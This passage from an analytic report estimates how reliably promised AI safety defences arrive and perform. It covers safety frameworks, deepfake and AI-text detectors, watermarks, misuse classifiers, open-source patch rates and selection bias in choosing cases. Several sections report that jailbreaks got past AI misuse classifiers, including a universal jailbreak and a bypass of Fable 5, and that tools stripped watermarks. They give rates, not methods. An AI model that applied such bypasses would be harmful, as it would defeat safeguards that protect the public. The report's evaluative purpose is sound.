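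The 60% is generous in that it includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had published frameworks before the Seoul summit and so were promising something they had already done. Without them, nine of 17 signatories (53%) kept the promise. The 60% could also be too low, because Mistral may have written a framework that outsiders cannot see. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories, including Mistral, to give one to the EU's AI Office.

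Publishing a framework does not show that it would prevent harm. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are deliberately demanding for such a young industry, but even a company that combined the best parts of all 12 frameworks would score only 54%.

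A company can also publish a framework and then weaken or ignore it. xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version dropped them, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if they approach a red line. All five companies still count among the 12 that kept the Seoul promise.

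The institute's grades cover more than published frameworks, but they too rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey.

### Advertised and measured performance

Testers can measure a detector's performance even if its maker has said little about it. The table compares makers' claims, or tools' scores on earlier tests, with results from harder or more independent tests.

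| Defence | Claim or earlier score | Later or outside result |
|---|---|---|
| Best entries in Facebook's deepfake contest, 2020 | 82.6% accuracy on the public test | 65.2% accuracy on hidden videos |
| Open-source deepfake detectors | High scores on older test sets | Scores roughly halved on fakes from 2024 |
| Labels for AI-made posts on social platforms | Automatic labelling | About 30% of 516 test posts labelled |
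| SynthID watermark in images | Survives cropping, resizing and compression | Researchers report removing 79% of marks; Google disputes this |
| Workado's detector of AI-written text | 98% accuracy | 53% accuracy |
| Pangram's detector of AI-written text | One false alarm in 10,000 texts | Almost no errors on about 2,000 human passages and AI versions |
| Anthropic's misuse classifiers, 2025 | 4.4% of automated jailbreaks succeed | Four of 339 public testers passed all eight levels |
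| Astra's refusals of cyber misuse | 91.5% of jailbreak requests refused | No outside figure in OpenAI's announcement |

### Deepfake detectors

Facebook ran the Deepfake Detection Challenge with Microsoft and other partners, and published the results in June 2020. More than 2,000 people took part. They trained their detectors on over 100,000 clips that Facebook had made with paid actors, and could check their progress on a public test. Facebook then ran the entries on 10,000 unseen clips, half of them from the internet. Half of the clips were genuine, so guessing would have scored 50%. The best entry beat guessing by about 15 points, compared with about 33 for the leader on the public test. The winner had ranked fourth on the public test.

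A detector learns the traces left by the tools that made its training examples, so it does worse on fakes from other tools. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, by Nuria Chandra and colleagues (2025), measured this on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated online in 2024. A detector's score was how often it rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine file, so a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Compared with older test sets, the scores of leading open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, and a nearly perfect detector that loses half its score does little better than guessing.

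Commercial detectors did better. The best ones were right about 78% of the time on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio, compared with the paper's estimate of about 90% for human forensic analysts. In March 2025 CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reported that none of the 16 leading detectors it had tested with a South Korean university could reliably identify deepfakes in real-world conditions. These tests used fakes from 2024 or earlier, so detectors that have not been retrained since then would probably do worse on the output of current video models.

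Chandra and colleagues worked with TrueMedia, a non-profit that offered a free deepfake detector and had signed the Munich accord. TrueMedia closed on 14 January 2025, while the Brennan Center was collecting replies. For its own request, the Brennan Center marked all eight of TrueMedia's commitments "not applicable". That was fair to TrueMedia, but it means a defence could disappear without lowering the score for that round.

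### Labels and watermarks

In February 2024 Meta said that in the coming months it would label AI images from companies such as Google, OpenAI and Adobe by reading the hidden marks in their files. TikTok announced in May 2024 that it would automatically label uploads carrying content credentials. In October 2025 *Indicator*, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube had labelled about 30% of 516 AI-made test posts. A much smaller test by the *Washington Post* that month had similar results. Only YouTube told users the video was fake, in a notice in the video's description.

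Google claimed that its SynthID watermark survives ordinary editing. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo published UnMarker, a tool that removes watermarks from images without knowing how the watermark works. They reported that it removed 79% of SynthID marks, a figure Google disputed. Surviving edits is a weaker claim than surviving a deliberate attack, so Google's claim may still be true. A forecaster who cares about misuse should still mark SynthID's performance as disputed. That would leave content credentials as the only one of the nine resolved case histories that has clearly performed as claimed.

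### Detectors of AI-written text

Many makers of text detectors claim an accuracy of 99% or more. In 2024 Liam Dugan and colleagues tested 12 detectors on RAID, a collection of more than six million AI-written texts. Small changes, such as a different setting on the language model or simple attempts to disguise the text, fooled the detectors.

The largest gap in the table comes from the US Federal Trade Commission's April 2025 action against Workado, which had advertised its detector as 98% accurate. Independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text, which the commission said was no better than a coin toss.

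Later tests show that a good text detector is possible. In August 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on nearly 2,000 passages written by people and on versions written by four AI models. The commercial detectors did well, and one of them, Pangram, almost never flagged human writing or missed AI text. It was the only detector that could keep false alarms below one in 200 without missing much AI text.

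Their test is too small to confirm Pangram's advertised rate of one false alarm in 10,000. Even if a detector makes no mistakes on 2,000 human texts, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 15 in 10,000. A university that checks 50,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse five students at the advertised rate, and 75 at a rate of 15 in 10,000.

The case histories count OpenAI's classifier as a failed promise, but another company, Pangram, delivered the same function about two years later. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether the question is about the company or the defence. A developer relying on its own team should count OpenAI's failure. A regulator who only needs a working detector from any company can count Pangram's as a late arrival, at least until evaders learn to get past it.

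### Misuse filters

A misuse filter is harder to measure because how well it works depends on who attacks it. Anthropic's 2025 tests of an early version of its classifiers are a rare case with figures for both the company's own tests and attacks by outsiders. In the company's automated tests, the classifiers cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version with eight levels. Within about a week, four of the 339 participants had passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

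These results are compatible because the 4.4% is a share of requests, while the public challenge shows whether any determined person can get through. The challenge is more relevant for a filter meant to stop a few capable attackers, because one success that spreads online can matter more than thousands of blocked attempts.

Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% is also a share of requests. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model's own training, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of at least one success. The same calculation gives a chance of over 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attempts are not independent, and Astra has other safeguards behind its refusals, but the calculation shows why a high refusal rate can't be the only protection.

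Past results can also overstate how well a model performs if it has seen the test before. When OpenAI measured Astra's ability to attack, the model scored 100% on a public benchmark. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might already have seen the answers, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. It did not say whether the jailbreaks in the refusal test were also new to Astra. OpenAI reported that outside testers had also attacked the safeguards, but it left the details to a later report.

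OpenAI also believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Outsiders can't easily check this, since the agents in that incident were running without those safeguards. The fairest outside check on a filter may be how it performs after release. Government testers rated the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 highly, but Amazon's researchers found a bypass that led to Fable 5's shutdown within three days.

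### Where the two kinds of check disagree

The widest disagreement is over the marking of AI-made content. Wang and colleagues gave Google and Meta full scores for watermarking and provenance, but both companies own platforms in *Indicator*'s test, where most AI-made posts went unlabelled. The White House commitment covers marking the output of a company's own models and helping to develop standards, but not showing the mark to platform users, so a company can keep its promise in full even if viewers aren't told that an image is AI-made.

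The 17% score for weight security may instead be an underestimate, possibly a large one, because companies have good reasons to keep quiet about how they protect their models. No public performance test can settle the matter, since companies would have to let outsiders try to steal their models and then publish the results. A forecaster should treat 17% as the rate of public evidence, not as the rate at which companies protect their weights.

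Pangram's detector did best in Chicago, but none of the pledge audits cover it because Pangram had not signed the pledges. Audits that start from a list of signatories miss defences from smaller companies and models from developers that never signed.

Of the pledge audits, only the one on Seoul gives a rate of arrival by a fixed date, and it concerns publishing a document. Writing a policy is easier than building a working monitor, and most of the signatories are large companies with legal and policy staff. The 53% to 60% that published a framework is therefore better read as an upper limit for technical defences than as a typical rate. The 33% of case histories that reached release on time is consistent with that, but nine hand-picked cases can't show how far below the limit the true rate is.

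## Field data on how fast software flaws are fixed

Software repairs provide much larger samples than the case histories because researchers report thousands of flaws a year and often record when each fix came out. The repair data also show part of the hardening that followed Anthropic's launch of Project Glasswing in April 2026.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

A researcher or an AI model finds a possible flaw. Somebody reproduces it, judges how serious it is and reports it privately to the software's maintainers. The maintainers write a fix and add it to the main branch, the copy of the code on which they do new work. Users are protected only after the maintainers release a version that includes the fix and the users install it.

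A fix can get stuck at any of these steps. Many projects support several older versions at once, and the maintainers have to copy each fix into all of them. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses Nisimi's search for security fixes that are on a project's main branch but missing from a released version. An open-source project's main branch is public, so an attacker can read the fix, work out the flaw and use it against anyone still running that release.

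Whoever finds a flaw usually sets a deadline for fixing it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days before it publishes the details. If a fix comes out in time, the team allows another 30 days for people to install it. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team names the affected product and the date the deadline expires.

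Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets similar rules. Maintainers get 90 days, with a possible 14-day extension, or seven days if attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw. Once a fix is out, Anthropic generally waits 45 days before publishing full technical details.

The maintainers, many of them volunteers, have promised nothing, and an outsider set their deadline, so the forecast to check is Anthropic's. On 22 May 2026, Anthropic attributed the small number of patches partly to being early in the 90-day window, and said it expected "many more patches to land soon". The natural reading is that most of the missing patches should have arrived by late August.

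### Three patch rates from the same dashboard

Anthropic scans open-source software for flaws with its models and publishes the totals on a dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records that, as of 22 May, 1,596 flaws had been reported to maintainers and 97 had been patched. By 2 November, the totals were 5,087 reported and 629 patched (Anthropic, 2026).

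| Patched flaws as a share of | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the models flagged | 97 of 23,019 (0.4%) | 629 of 37,966 (1.7%) |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 97 of 1,596 (6.1%) | 629 of 5,087 (12.4%) |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 97 of 1,451 (6.7%) | 629 of 3,635 (17.3%) |

The 12.4% is the best of the three figures for judging how maintainers respond, since they can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. The 1.7% also reflects delays in Anthropic's own queue. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic had not yet reported many of the flaws they confirmed. An attacker with a similar model wouldn't have to wait for that queue, so the 1.7% gives a developer a better idea of how much of the danger has gone, although some of the candidates are false alarms.

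The 17.3% is the 629 patched flaws divided by the 3,635 acknowledged ones. It isn't a proper patch rate for maintainers who engaged with the reports, because Anthropic counts a patch whether or not the maintainer replied, so some of the 629 may not be among the 3,635.

The denominator also changed between the two dates. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the November update stopped counting many reports that turned out to duplicate other findings. The dashboard's ledger, a public list of individual findings, marks 1,654 entries as duplicates. If all of them had still counted as reported, the patched share would have been 9.3% instead of 12.4%. Removing duplicates is right, but part of the rise since May may come from this change in counting.

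### Why VulnCheck counts 217 fixes

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, was much more critical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 217 fixes, or 0.6% of the candidates, and calculated that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September but only 15 fixes.

Anthropic publishes both counts of fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 629 is the dashboard's total of patched flaws, while 217 is the number marked "fixed" in the ledger. For each finding, the ledger first shows only a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that Anthropic hasn't changed its account. Anthropic names the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure window closes, normally 45 days after a patch. Many patched flaws may therefore not yet be marked "fixed" in the ledger.

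The 45-day wait before a patch enters Anthropic's ledger explains only part of the gap between the ledger and the dashboard. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 421 patches on the dashboard in early September and 202 in the ledger. The 45 days for all 421 had passed by 2 November, but the ledger then showed only 217. Either Anthropic extended the wait for about half of them or it is slow to update the ledger. The dashboard's total rose by 208 over the same two months, so the ledger's increase of 15 mostly reflects how Anthropic keeps the ledger.

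VulnCheck's own research also suggests that 217 is too low. It found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. The 442 can't confirm the 629 either, because a CVE entry doesn't prove that a flaw was fixed, and some of these flaws may fall outside the open-source programme.

Several of VulnCheck's other criticisms are better supported. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of its findings are real, but that rate covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms have reviewed. It also counts flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that review, often because the maintainers had asked for everything, and warns that these reports may include false positives.

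The models also overrate how serious the flaws are. Among flaws with both ratings in September, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Another 18 flaws had been fixed before Anthropic reported them, which is likely to happen more often the longer findings wait in a queue.

VulnCheck cites attackers' use of only two of the 442 flaws as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But we would also expect few attacks if maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers learned about them.

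### Reasons the true number of patches may differ

Anthropic probably misses some patches because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then has to find the change by scanning the code with Claude. The dashboard also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products under Project Glasswing, as KIberblick points out.

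False alarms lower the rate as well, because nobody can patch a flaw that doesn't exist. If half of the 3,225 unreviewed reports were wrong, the 629 patches would cover 18% of the real flaws rather than 12.4%.

Other problems could make the total too high. Anthropic's main page defines a patched flaw as one for which maintainers have created and released a fix, but its glossary requires only that a patch "has landed" after the report, which would include fixes merged into the main branch but not yet released. Some maintainers would also have found and fixed the same flaw without Anthropic's report. The totals don't identify either kind of case, and outsiders can't yet check most of the 629.

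Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while almost nothing had been patched. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, because the details would help attackers. But it could publish how many of the flaws reported each month have been patched without identifying any project.

### What happened to the flaws reported by May

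Such a breakdown would show how many of the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May have since been patched. The published totals give only a range. At least 97 have been patched, since that many already were in May. The most it could be is 629, if every patch on the November dashboard was for a flaw in the May group. The share is therefore between 6% and 39%, provided that Anthropic's definitions stayed the same.

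The November totals are not quite comparable with the May reports, because they cover other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview and exclude duplicates. If a fifth of the May reports were duplicates, the group would shrink to about 1,277 flaws and the upper limit would rise to 49%.

The September figure puts a tighter limit on the share of flaws fixed on time. Every flaw in the May group had passed its 90-day deadline by 20 August, or by 3 September with the 14-day extension. Anthropic knew of 421 patches around then. Even if all of them were for the 1,596 flaws reported in the May group, only 26% of the group had a known patch by the deadline, so most of the patches Anthropic expected "soon" had not arrived. The true share could be higher if Anthropic missed many silent fixes or if many of the reports were mistaken, since maintainers had asked to receive 1,129 of them without review.

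It is too early to judge the fix rate for reports sent since May. Excluding withdrawn and duplicate entries, the ledger held about 2,300 reported flaws in early September and about 5,080 in November, so more than half of the November total had probably been with maintainers for less than 90 days. The 12.4% figure counts these censored cases as failures unless a patch has already arrived. Leaving them out and crediting every known patch to the older reports gives an upper limit of 27%.

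### The two-week average

In May Anthropic also wrote that high- and critical-severity flaws take two weeks to patch on average. That is hard to reconcile with the 75 patches for 530 severe flaws it reported in the same post, because at that speed most of the backlog would have cleared within a month or two.

If maintainers fixed flaws at a steady rate, taking 14 days on average, they would have fixed 14% of them, the share Anthropic reported, about two days after receiving the reports. But many reports were much older. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reports that on 9 June ten findings were past their 90 days and 168 more would reach that point within 30 days. Those 178 findings were at least six weeks old when Anthropic published its average. At a steady two-week pace, maintainers would have fixed about 169 of them, yet they had fixed only 97 flaws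 of any age. The 178 include less serious flaws, which maintainers may leave for longer, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Anthropic does not explain how it calculated the average. The average most likely covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed. Early in a programme, these must be the ones fixed quickly, because a flaw that takes six months to fix can't enter the average until six months have passed. A forecaster should treat "two weeks" as the average for the fastest 14% and use a survival curve for the rest.

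### Volunteers and companies that fix their own code

Companies repaired their own software much faster. Anthropic reported in May that customers of Claude Security, its tool for scanning a company's own code, had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, about 100 a day. The open-source dashboard gained 532 patches in 164 days between May and November, about three a day.

The comparison exaggerates the difference. Anthropic did not say how many companies took part or how many flaws they found, so the 2,100 cannot be converted into a fix rate, and it may include many minor problems. Still, Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because a company can assign an engineer to a flaw in its own code the same day, while an open-source fix usually waits for a volunteer, who also has to agree on when to publish it.

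Firefox shows how quickly a well-staffed open-source project can fix flaws. Its developer, Mozilla, asked Anthropic to send its findings in bulk without checking each one. According to Anthropic, it submitted 112 reports, and Mozilla fixed most of the issues in the next suitable release, Firefox 148. Mozilla later found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview.

Volunteers can't absorb reports at that rate. Some maintainers asked Anthropic in May to slow down. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool built into a great many products. Of five curl findings that Anthropic had presented as confirmed, only one was a vulnerability, and it was minor. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that in a later batch of 34, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and the rest awaited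 assessment. Since 26 October curl has required reports of low or medium severity to be made publicly, because of the number of reports arriving from all sources.

One project is a small sample, and curl is unusually well examined, so a new scan has less left to find. But every mistaken report takes time that a maintainer could spend on a real flaw. On 8 October Anthropic opened a scanning service that open-source projects can request. Maintainers check the results themselves, which should shorten Anthropic's queue but could add to the maintainers' backlog.

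Verifying flaws before reporting them seems to make maintainers more likely to fix them. KIberblick does this with every finding from its own AI-assisted search. By its own count, maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported to 15 projects, though it may have chosen more responsive projects. KIberblick also admits that its method is slow, so it may find fewer flaws.

TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* describes two plans announced on 28 May. Red Hat and IBM plan a $5 billion project, with 20,000 engineers, to find flaws and distribute tested fixes. The security company Chainguard has pledged $50 million and 100 engineers, and wants to become a maintainer of last resort for neglected software. A forecaster should treat both plans as promised countermeasures rather than as a reason to assume faster repairs now.

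### Project Zero's longer record

Project Zero has been reporting flaws with a 90-day deadline for over a decade, mostly to large vendors with paid security teams. Its results are far better than Glasswing's. Schoen (2022) counted 376 flaws reported between 2019 and 2021. Vendors had fixed 351 of them (93.4%) and declined to fix 14. Of the other 11, eight were overdue and three were still within the deadline.

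The average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021, according to Techzine. In 2021 Microsoft took 76 days on average, Apple 62 and the Linux developers 15. The Linux figure shows that an open-source project can be faster than a company if it has enough skilled people.

The 93.4% counts all flaws that were eventually fixed, including those fixed late. CPS-VO's *Vulnerabilities Found by Google Researchers in 2021 Got Patched on Average* reports that about 5% passed both the deadline and the 14-day grace period. That 5% apparently excludes the 14 flaws vendors declined to fix, since those and the eight overdue ones would alone make up nearly 6%. Counting the 14 as misses raises the share to about 9%.

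An older count shows how much a grace period can matter. AskWoody's *Google Project Zero* quotes the team's figures for 1,434 flaws over four and a half years. Vendors fixed 1,224 within 90 days and another 174 within the grace period, and Project Zero published 36 without a fix. The headline's figure of 97.5% fixed within 90 days includes the grace period. The rate for 90 days alone is 85%.

Google (2015) had published the same 85% years earlier, but calculated it only from the 154 flaws that vendors had "fixed so far". Anthropic's two-week figure probably comes from the same kind of calculation. Leaving out unfixed flaws made little difference for Project Zero, because vendors eventually fixed nearly all of them. It is badly misleading when most cases are still open, as 86% were in the May data on severe flaws.

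The two records differ in too many ways to give a single base rate. Project Zero reported about ten flaws a month over those three years, nearly half to Microsoft and Apple, and its researchers chose their targets. Anthropic reported thousands in under a year to 680 projects. A developer that expects a large vendor to fix a handful of well-documented flaws can reasonably start by assuming that 85% to 90% will be fixed on time. For thousands of flaws spread over volunteer projects, the better starting point is the Glasswing limits, which put the share fixed by the deadline at no more than about a quarter.

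### How long firms take to install fixes

Once a fix is out, the organisations that use the software have to install it. Verizon's yearly report on data breaches tracks how quickly they do this for flaws in a catalogue kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Attackers are already using every flaw in that catalogue, so firms have more reason to fix these quickly than most other flaws.

Organisations are nonetheless getting slower at fixing these flaws. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the 13,000 organisations studied had fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% a year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop adds that the typical firm had more flaws from the catalogue to fix than the previous year's 11. These changes came before AI models began finding flaws in large numbers, so the figures can't show how that has affected the backlog.

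If firms had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, the 43-day median cannot cover all flaws, because fewer than half had been fixed. The median probably covers only completed repairs, or counts individual machines rather than whole firms, so it does not mean that half of all firms are safe after six weeks. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes a better approach, in which the security company Qualys plots the more than one billion repair records it supplied for the DBIR as a survival curve.

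A vendor that takes 52 days to write a fix and a customer that takes 43 days to install it need about three months in total, well within the eight months by which Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that openly downloadable models lag the frontier. These typical times mainly describe completed repairs, though. They exclude flaws still waiting in Anthropic's queue, flaws that volunteers have not reached, and machines that nobody updates, any one of which is enough for an attacker.

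## Selection bias in the choice of cases

Project Zero can count every flaw it reports because it keeps the list itself. Nobody keeps a list of promised AI defences, so a forecaster has to find the promises one by one. If broken promises are easier to find than kept ones, the estimated on-time rate will be too low, however carefully the forecaster scores each case.

Political scientists have the same problem when they compare countries. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) examined the belief, then common among scholars of development, that keeping trade unions weak helps poor countries grow. These scholars had mostly studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast and controlled their unions. But they had picked those countries for their growth, so they could not tell how many slow-growing countries also had weak unions.

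Geddes scored developing countries on a four-point scale of labour repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth within East Asia but 7% in the wider sample, where the slope was slightly negative. She did not claim to have disproved the theory that repression promotes growth, because her test left out other influences on growth.

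The East Asian specialists chose countries from the region they knew, without regard to growth rate. But that region's economies grew by 5.2% a year on average, against 1.0% in Africa, so choosing by region came close to choosing by outcome. Press coverage can bias a list of AI defences in the same way, because the press is more likely to cover a defence when something goes wrong. Most of the eleven promises in the hand-made case table drew press coverage.

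Geddes also re-examined Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions, which starts from the French, Russian and Chinese cases and traces each back to military pressure from abroad. In Latin American countries with the social structure the theory requires, Geddes found eight serious military defeats, only one of which was followed by a revolution within 20 years. Similarly, the release of OpenAI's text watermark soon after an EU law required it doesn't show that legal duties speed up defences in general. To learn whether they do, a forecaster would need to examine every such duty, including those that companies ignored.

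### How a list of promises gets distorted

Journalists have more reason to revisit a promised countermeasure that failed than one that keeps working. In January 2004 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told an audience in Davos that spam would be "solved" within two years, as CBS News' *Gates* reported. Five years later, *Bill Gates' Spam Solution Prediction Rings Hollow* (Prince, 2009) returned to the forecast because spam was still a nuisance.

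People forget countermeasures that succeed quietly, such as spam filtering and card-fraud detection, but a fair list of cases must be able to include them. Răileanu and Luca (2026) report in *VBSpam email security comparative review* that nine of 11 publicly tested products caught over 99% of about 98,000 spam emails in May 2026. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, the industry prevented £1.33 billion of card fraud in 2025 and lost £594.9 million, and losses relative to card turnover had fallen by about a third since 2016.

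Withdrawn promises can disappear from a company's website. Apple's website described its scanner for child-abuse images as "coming later this year" until 10 December 2021, when Apple removed the references, according to IAPP's *Apple removes CSAM references from its website* (2021). Apple had already postponed the scanner and said that nothing had changed. A list compiled from Apple's own pages a month later would have missed the promise, though outsiders had recorded it, for example in the Free Speech Project's *Release of proposed Apple surveillance software to fight child sexual abuse delayed* (2021).

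A company that deletes a promise has not always broken it. In 2025 Anthropic took down, apparently without notice, several commitments it had made to the White House in 2023, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, which drew on findings by the watchdog group The Midas Project. The commitments concerned sharing information and research on bias, not technical defences. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), so a forecaster who treated the deletion as a withdrawal would have scored it wrongly.

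Vague promises, such as Gates's promise to solve spam, are hard to score. Within days, a Microsoft spokesman restated it more loosely, saying that spam would be down to "a very manageable level" (Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam*). Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft’s Spam Solution Promise* concluded that the verdict depended on how one defined "solving" the problem. Five years after Davos, Prince called the prediction hollow, while Smith's *Dr Gates was right* judged it mostly right in principle, despite putting spam at 95% of all email. Leaving out vague promises could still bias the sample, because companies may choose looser words when they doubt they can deliver. The remaining promises would then be the ones they were surest of.

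Several cases may share one cause. Two N-able products in the spam test, Mail Assure and SpamExperts, had catch rates identical to three decimal places, both overall and on every stream of email. They almost certainly use the same filter, so counting them as two successes overstates the evidence. Another vendor, Bluepex, uses an anti-malware engine from Bitdefender, which also had its own product in the test.

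Analysts usually know the outcomes when they choose their cases. The choice of end date also matters. Geddes gives the example of the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that Chile would bring inflation under control once the groups competing for income saw that their contest was futile. His data ended in 1961, when inflation was 10%, down from 84% in 1955. Inflation then rose again, and there is no sign in the figures up to 1972 that anyone had learned that the contest was futile. Similarly, a count of the case histories that stopped at the end of September 2026 would have found that five of the nine resolved defences had been released. By December, seven had been released.

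### Correcting for failures that are easier to find

Press coverage puts too many failures on a list, while deleted web pages leave too many off. A forecaster who can estimate the net effect can correct for it. Let F be the true failure rate, R the failure rate on the list, and k the number of times likelier a failure is than a success to get onto the list. For every 100 promises, 100F fail and 100(1 − F) succeed. Each failure counts k times as much as a success, so the list shows

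R = kF / (kF + 1 − F)

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and collecting the terms in F gives

R = F × (R + k(1 − R))

F = R / (R + k(1 − R))

Suppose that 70% of the cases on the list failed and that failures are three times as likely as successes to be listed. Then F, the failure rate among all promises, is 0.7 / (0.7 + 3 × 0.3) = 0.7 / 1.6, or about 44%. As a check, out of 1,000 promises, about 438 fail and 562 succeed. If 30% of the failures and 10% of the successes reach the list, it holds 131 failures and 56 successes, so 131 of the 187 listed cases, or 70%, are failures.

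| How much likelier a failure is to get onto the list | True failure rate if the list shows 70% |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 82% |
| Equally likely | 70% |
| 1.5 times | 61% |
| 2 times | 54% |
| 3 times | 44% |
| 5 times | 32% |
| 10 times | 19% |

The forecast depends heavily on how much more likely broken promises are than kept ones to appear on the forecaster's list of cases, which nobody has measured for AI defences. A forecaster could estimate this by reading every announcement one company made in one year and checking which of the promises were already on the list. If the company made 20 promises and broke eight, and the list had six of the broken ones and three of the kept ones, then it included 75% of the broken promises and 25% of the kept ones, so broken promises were three times as likely to be listed.

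The formula also assumes that all failures are equally easy to find. A famous company's failure is much easier to find than a small company's, so it would be better to estimate the factor separately for well-known and obscure companies. If no defence on the list reached wide use by its due date, the estimated rate is zero even after correction.

### A procedure for building the list

A forecaster should start from documents that contain promises, such as company announcements, safety frameworks, system cards, testimony and statutes, before looking at what became of those promises. The forecaster fixes the organisations and the period in advance, then lists every passage that commits someone to a defence. The organisations should include email providers and banks, because otherwise the list would leave out spam filters and fraud detection. If the list is too long to score, Geddes advises sampling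 from it at random.

Exclusions should follow written rules that anyone can apply without knowing how a case turned out. Geddes left out countries with Communist governments, those with fewer than a million people, rich oil exporters and countries in civil war for more than a third of the period, all of which can be identified without knowing their growth rates. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) used computer simulations to test rules for choosing cases and found that some lead to valid conclusions much more reliably than others. They studied claims about causes, not rates, but their result is a good reason to state the rule and stick to it.

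The documents that list commitments change, so the forecaster needs dated copies. Anthropic keeps an overview of its voluntary commitments on its Transparency Hub and revises it in place. One version is dated 28 August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and another 23 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). A list drawn only from the newer version could miss any commitment dropped in between.

The arrival criteria should be set next, before anybody looks up an outcome. They should name the stage that counts, the evidence required, any grace period, a default deadline for undated promises, and the length of silence that counts as abandonment. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, notes that debates on the subject are sometimes hindered by misunderstandings about the dependent variable, the outcome a study is trying to explain. "Arrived" can be misunderstood in the same way.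 For Gates's promise, a criterion might be that a typical user of a major email service sees fewer than one spam message a day by January 2006. The criterion would also have to specify whether ordinary filters count, since the methods Gates described would have made senders solve a puzzle or pay.

Judging a countermeasure's performance requires a rule about whose measurements count. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Gmail passes if the rule accepts the maker's figures, but if the rule requires an outside test, its performance stays "unclear" until somebody finds one.

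Two people should then score every case separately and publish their agreement rate, corrected for chance. Prince and Smith show how much two readers of the same promise can disagree. It would help if someone else collected the promises, and if the scorers read the wording and the criteria before they saw any coverage of the outcome. Promises not yet due stay on the list as censored cases, with their announcement dates, so that they can be included in a survival curve.

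### Reporting a range instead of one number

Some outcomes will still be missing. Econometricians deal with this by partial identification, which means working out the range of answers the data allow instead of assuming enough to get a single one. Charles Manski did much to develop the method. His *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) covers missing outcomes and also sampling by outcome, which is the problem the correction formula addresses.

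The simplest way to bound a success rate is to count every missing case first as a failure and then as a success. The lecture slides *Partial Identification* apply this to houses that never go on sale. Nobody knows whether these houses would have found a buyer, so the lower bound assumes that none would and the upper bound assumes that all would. The gap between the bounds equals the share of missing cases.

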